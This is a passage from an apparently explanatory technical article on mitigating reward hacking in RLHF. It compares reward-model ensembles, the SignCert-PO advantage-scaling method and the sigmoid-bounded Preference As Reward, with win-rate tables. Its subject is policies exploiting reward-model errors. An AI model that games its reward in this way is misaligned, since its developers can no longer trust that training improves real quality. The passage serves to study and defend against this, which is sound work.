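| Summaries | Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 91.2% |
| Assistant | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
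| Assistant | Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 50.8% |

On the assistant task, training against a single reward model made the policy worse. The ensemble prevented most or all of this damage but left the policy almost no better than it started. On summaries, the ensemble did worse than the single model every time. Its members were smaller and so probably less accurate, although larger members did not help the 1-billion-parameter policy. Four of the six ensemble results come from a single run.

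SignCert-PO, Ono and colleagues' method, estimates uncertainty from one reward model. A reward model's last layer computes the score as a weighted sum of features. For each response, the method finds the smallest change in these weights that would flip the sign of the advantage:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{|\hat{A}_j|}{\|h_j - \bar{h}\|}$$

where $h_j$ contains the features of response $j$ and $\bar{h}$ is their average over responses to the same prompt. The method then multiplies the advantage by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta_j$. Suppose two responses both have an advantage of 0.2, but their features are at distances of 1 and 4 from the average. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, the advantage of the typical response keeps 75% of its size and that of the unusual one drops to zero.

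This takes almost no extra time and gave the best results in five of the six comparisons in the table. But Ono and colleagues chose each method's settings by the gold win rate, which developers without a gold judge could not do. SignCert-PO did not replace the KL penalty, because the gold score still collapsed at a coefficient of 0.001. It can also penalise a correct answer for being unusual, as an ensemble can.

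### Bounding the reward

A different approach limits how much reward an error can bring. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compare ways of transforming the learned score before training on it. Unlike potential-based shaping, these transformations add nothing for intermediate steps. Their own method, Preference As Reward (PAR), passes the score through a sigmoid:

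$$r_{\mathrm{PAR}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(U(y) - U(y_{\mathrm{ref}}))}}$$

Here $y_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference response to the same prompt. For a reward model trained on preferences, the result is the predicted probability that a person would prefer the new response to $y_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

The transformed reward flattens as the score rises. Raising the score from 0 to 1 above the reference response adds 0.23 to the reward, while raising it from 6 to 7 adds less than 0.002. Bounding the reward also fixes the case where the KL penalty failed. An error of 1,000 can now raise the reward by at most 0.5, so the best policy under a KL penalty avoids the exploit at any coefficient above 0.005, rather than only above 10.

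Fu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter policy with PPO. The table shows length-adjusted win rates against the starting policy, so 50% means no improvement.

| Reward | After one epoch | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Score clipped to a running range | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| Reward model with averaged weights | 60.7% | 70.0% |
| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 69.0% |
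| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% |

PAR kept the policy good for much longer than the raw score did, though it did not produce a better policy than the raw score's best. This is useful when developers can't measure true reward often enough to know when to stop training. In two-epoch runs, PAR stayed effective, but the reward model with averaged weights, a method related to ensembling, did not. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved win rates with the raw score.

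Clipping probably failed because its range followed the running average. The upper limit rose with the policy's scores, so the policy could keep gaining from higher scores. A fixed bound doesn't have this problem, but normalising advantages can partly undo the bound's effect by magnifying small differences in reward. Fu and colleagues found that PAR helped only slightly with GRPO, which normalises in this way, though GRPO showed no exploitation in their set-up even without PAR.

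Bounding the reward removes real differences among the best outputs. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades stocks, where a few huge gains and losses matter most and a bounded reward would train the agent to ignore them. Pass-or-fail scores, the extreme case, lose little information when answers are either right or wrong, but they lose more when quality has no natural upper limit, as in writing.
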